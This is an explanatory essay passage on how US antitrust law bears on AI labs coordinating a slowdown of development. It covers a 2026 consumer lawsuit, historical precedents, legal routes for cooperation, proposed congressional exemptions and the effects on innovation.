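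In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company wouldn't wait for one. Supporting a slowdown in public doesn't prove an agreement, so the case may fail. But antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the companies would owe $1.8 billion.

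Antitrust enforcers have good reasons to be suspicious when competitors say they are working together for the public's benefit. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls while they claimed to be researching them together, and the carmakers settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The court held that competitors can't justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

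AI labs asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and such an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse".

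Even so, legal uncertainty seems to discourage some harmless cooperation. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that company lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs about security. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only public ones. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may hold back work on unreleased models. Labs also have commercial reasons to hide those models from each other, so the law may not be the main obstacle.

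Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs already have more room to work together than the debate suggests. American law offers several kinds of protection:

| Route | What labs get | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to sue over a plan | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Registered research venture | Courts weigh benefits against harms, and damages aren't tripled | It doesn't cover a general agreement to limit output |
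| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A legal defence for actions the government has approved and supervises | The government has to sponsor the agreement |

The government used the third route in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. This route might suit a slowdown best, because officials would be present when competitors met.

The antitrust agencies could also issue clearer guidance. They withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants the new guidelines to include a safe harbour for AI safety and cybersecurity. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that antitrust policy can allow safety work without giving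 up its core principles. But guidelines don't bind courts, so they would give little protection to labs that agreed to pause.

Congress could write a narrow antitrust exemption that lets AI developers agree to pause development. It might cover only agreements that an agency had approved and published, expire after a year, and ban any discussion of prices or customers. Smaller developers would need a chance to object, because a limit based on current capabilities could preserve the leaders' advantage.

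Congress could also set the limit itself, though it has so far not passed a law that does so. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for one. A law would answer Ferguson's objection, since the labs would get the regulation they say they want without permission to make private deals.

### Innovation and foreign competitors

Many opponents of intervention fear that it would slow American companies down and help China catch up. The Justice Department seems to feel this pressure too. When reporters asked about the deal between Nvidia and Hugging Face, it declined to comment but said it would keep prioritising "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI.

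The danger to American AI companies depends on the remedy. Better disclosure wouldn't leave American labs with fewer chips. If regulators blocked the Hugging Face purchase, both companies would keep their current engineers and technology. Breaking up Google could do more damage, because its chip designers and AI researchers work closely together.

An American slowdown that left out China would carry the clearest risk. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, so a six-month pause could erase most of the leading labs' advantage unless they kept stronger models in reserve. Chinese companies would still have trouble overtaking the leaders because they own so little of the world's AI compute.

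Antitrust action can also speed up innovation. In 1956 AT&T settled an earlier case by agreeing to license all its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that other companies, especially young and small ones, then produced more inventions that built on those patents. The increase came only outside the telephone-equipment industry. Within that industry, AT&T still bought from its own subsidiary, so newcomers could use the patents but lacked customers. A start-up with a free open-weight model could face the same problem if it can't get computing power or reach users.
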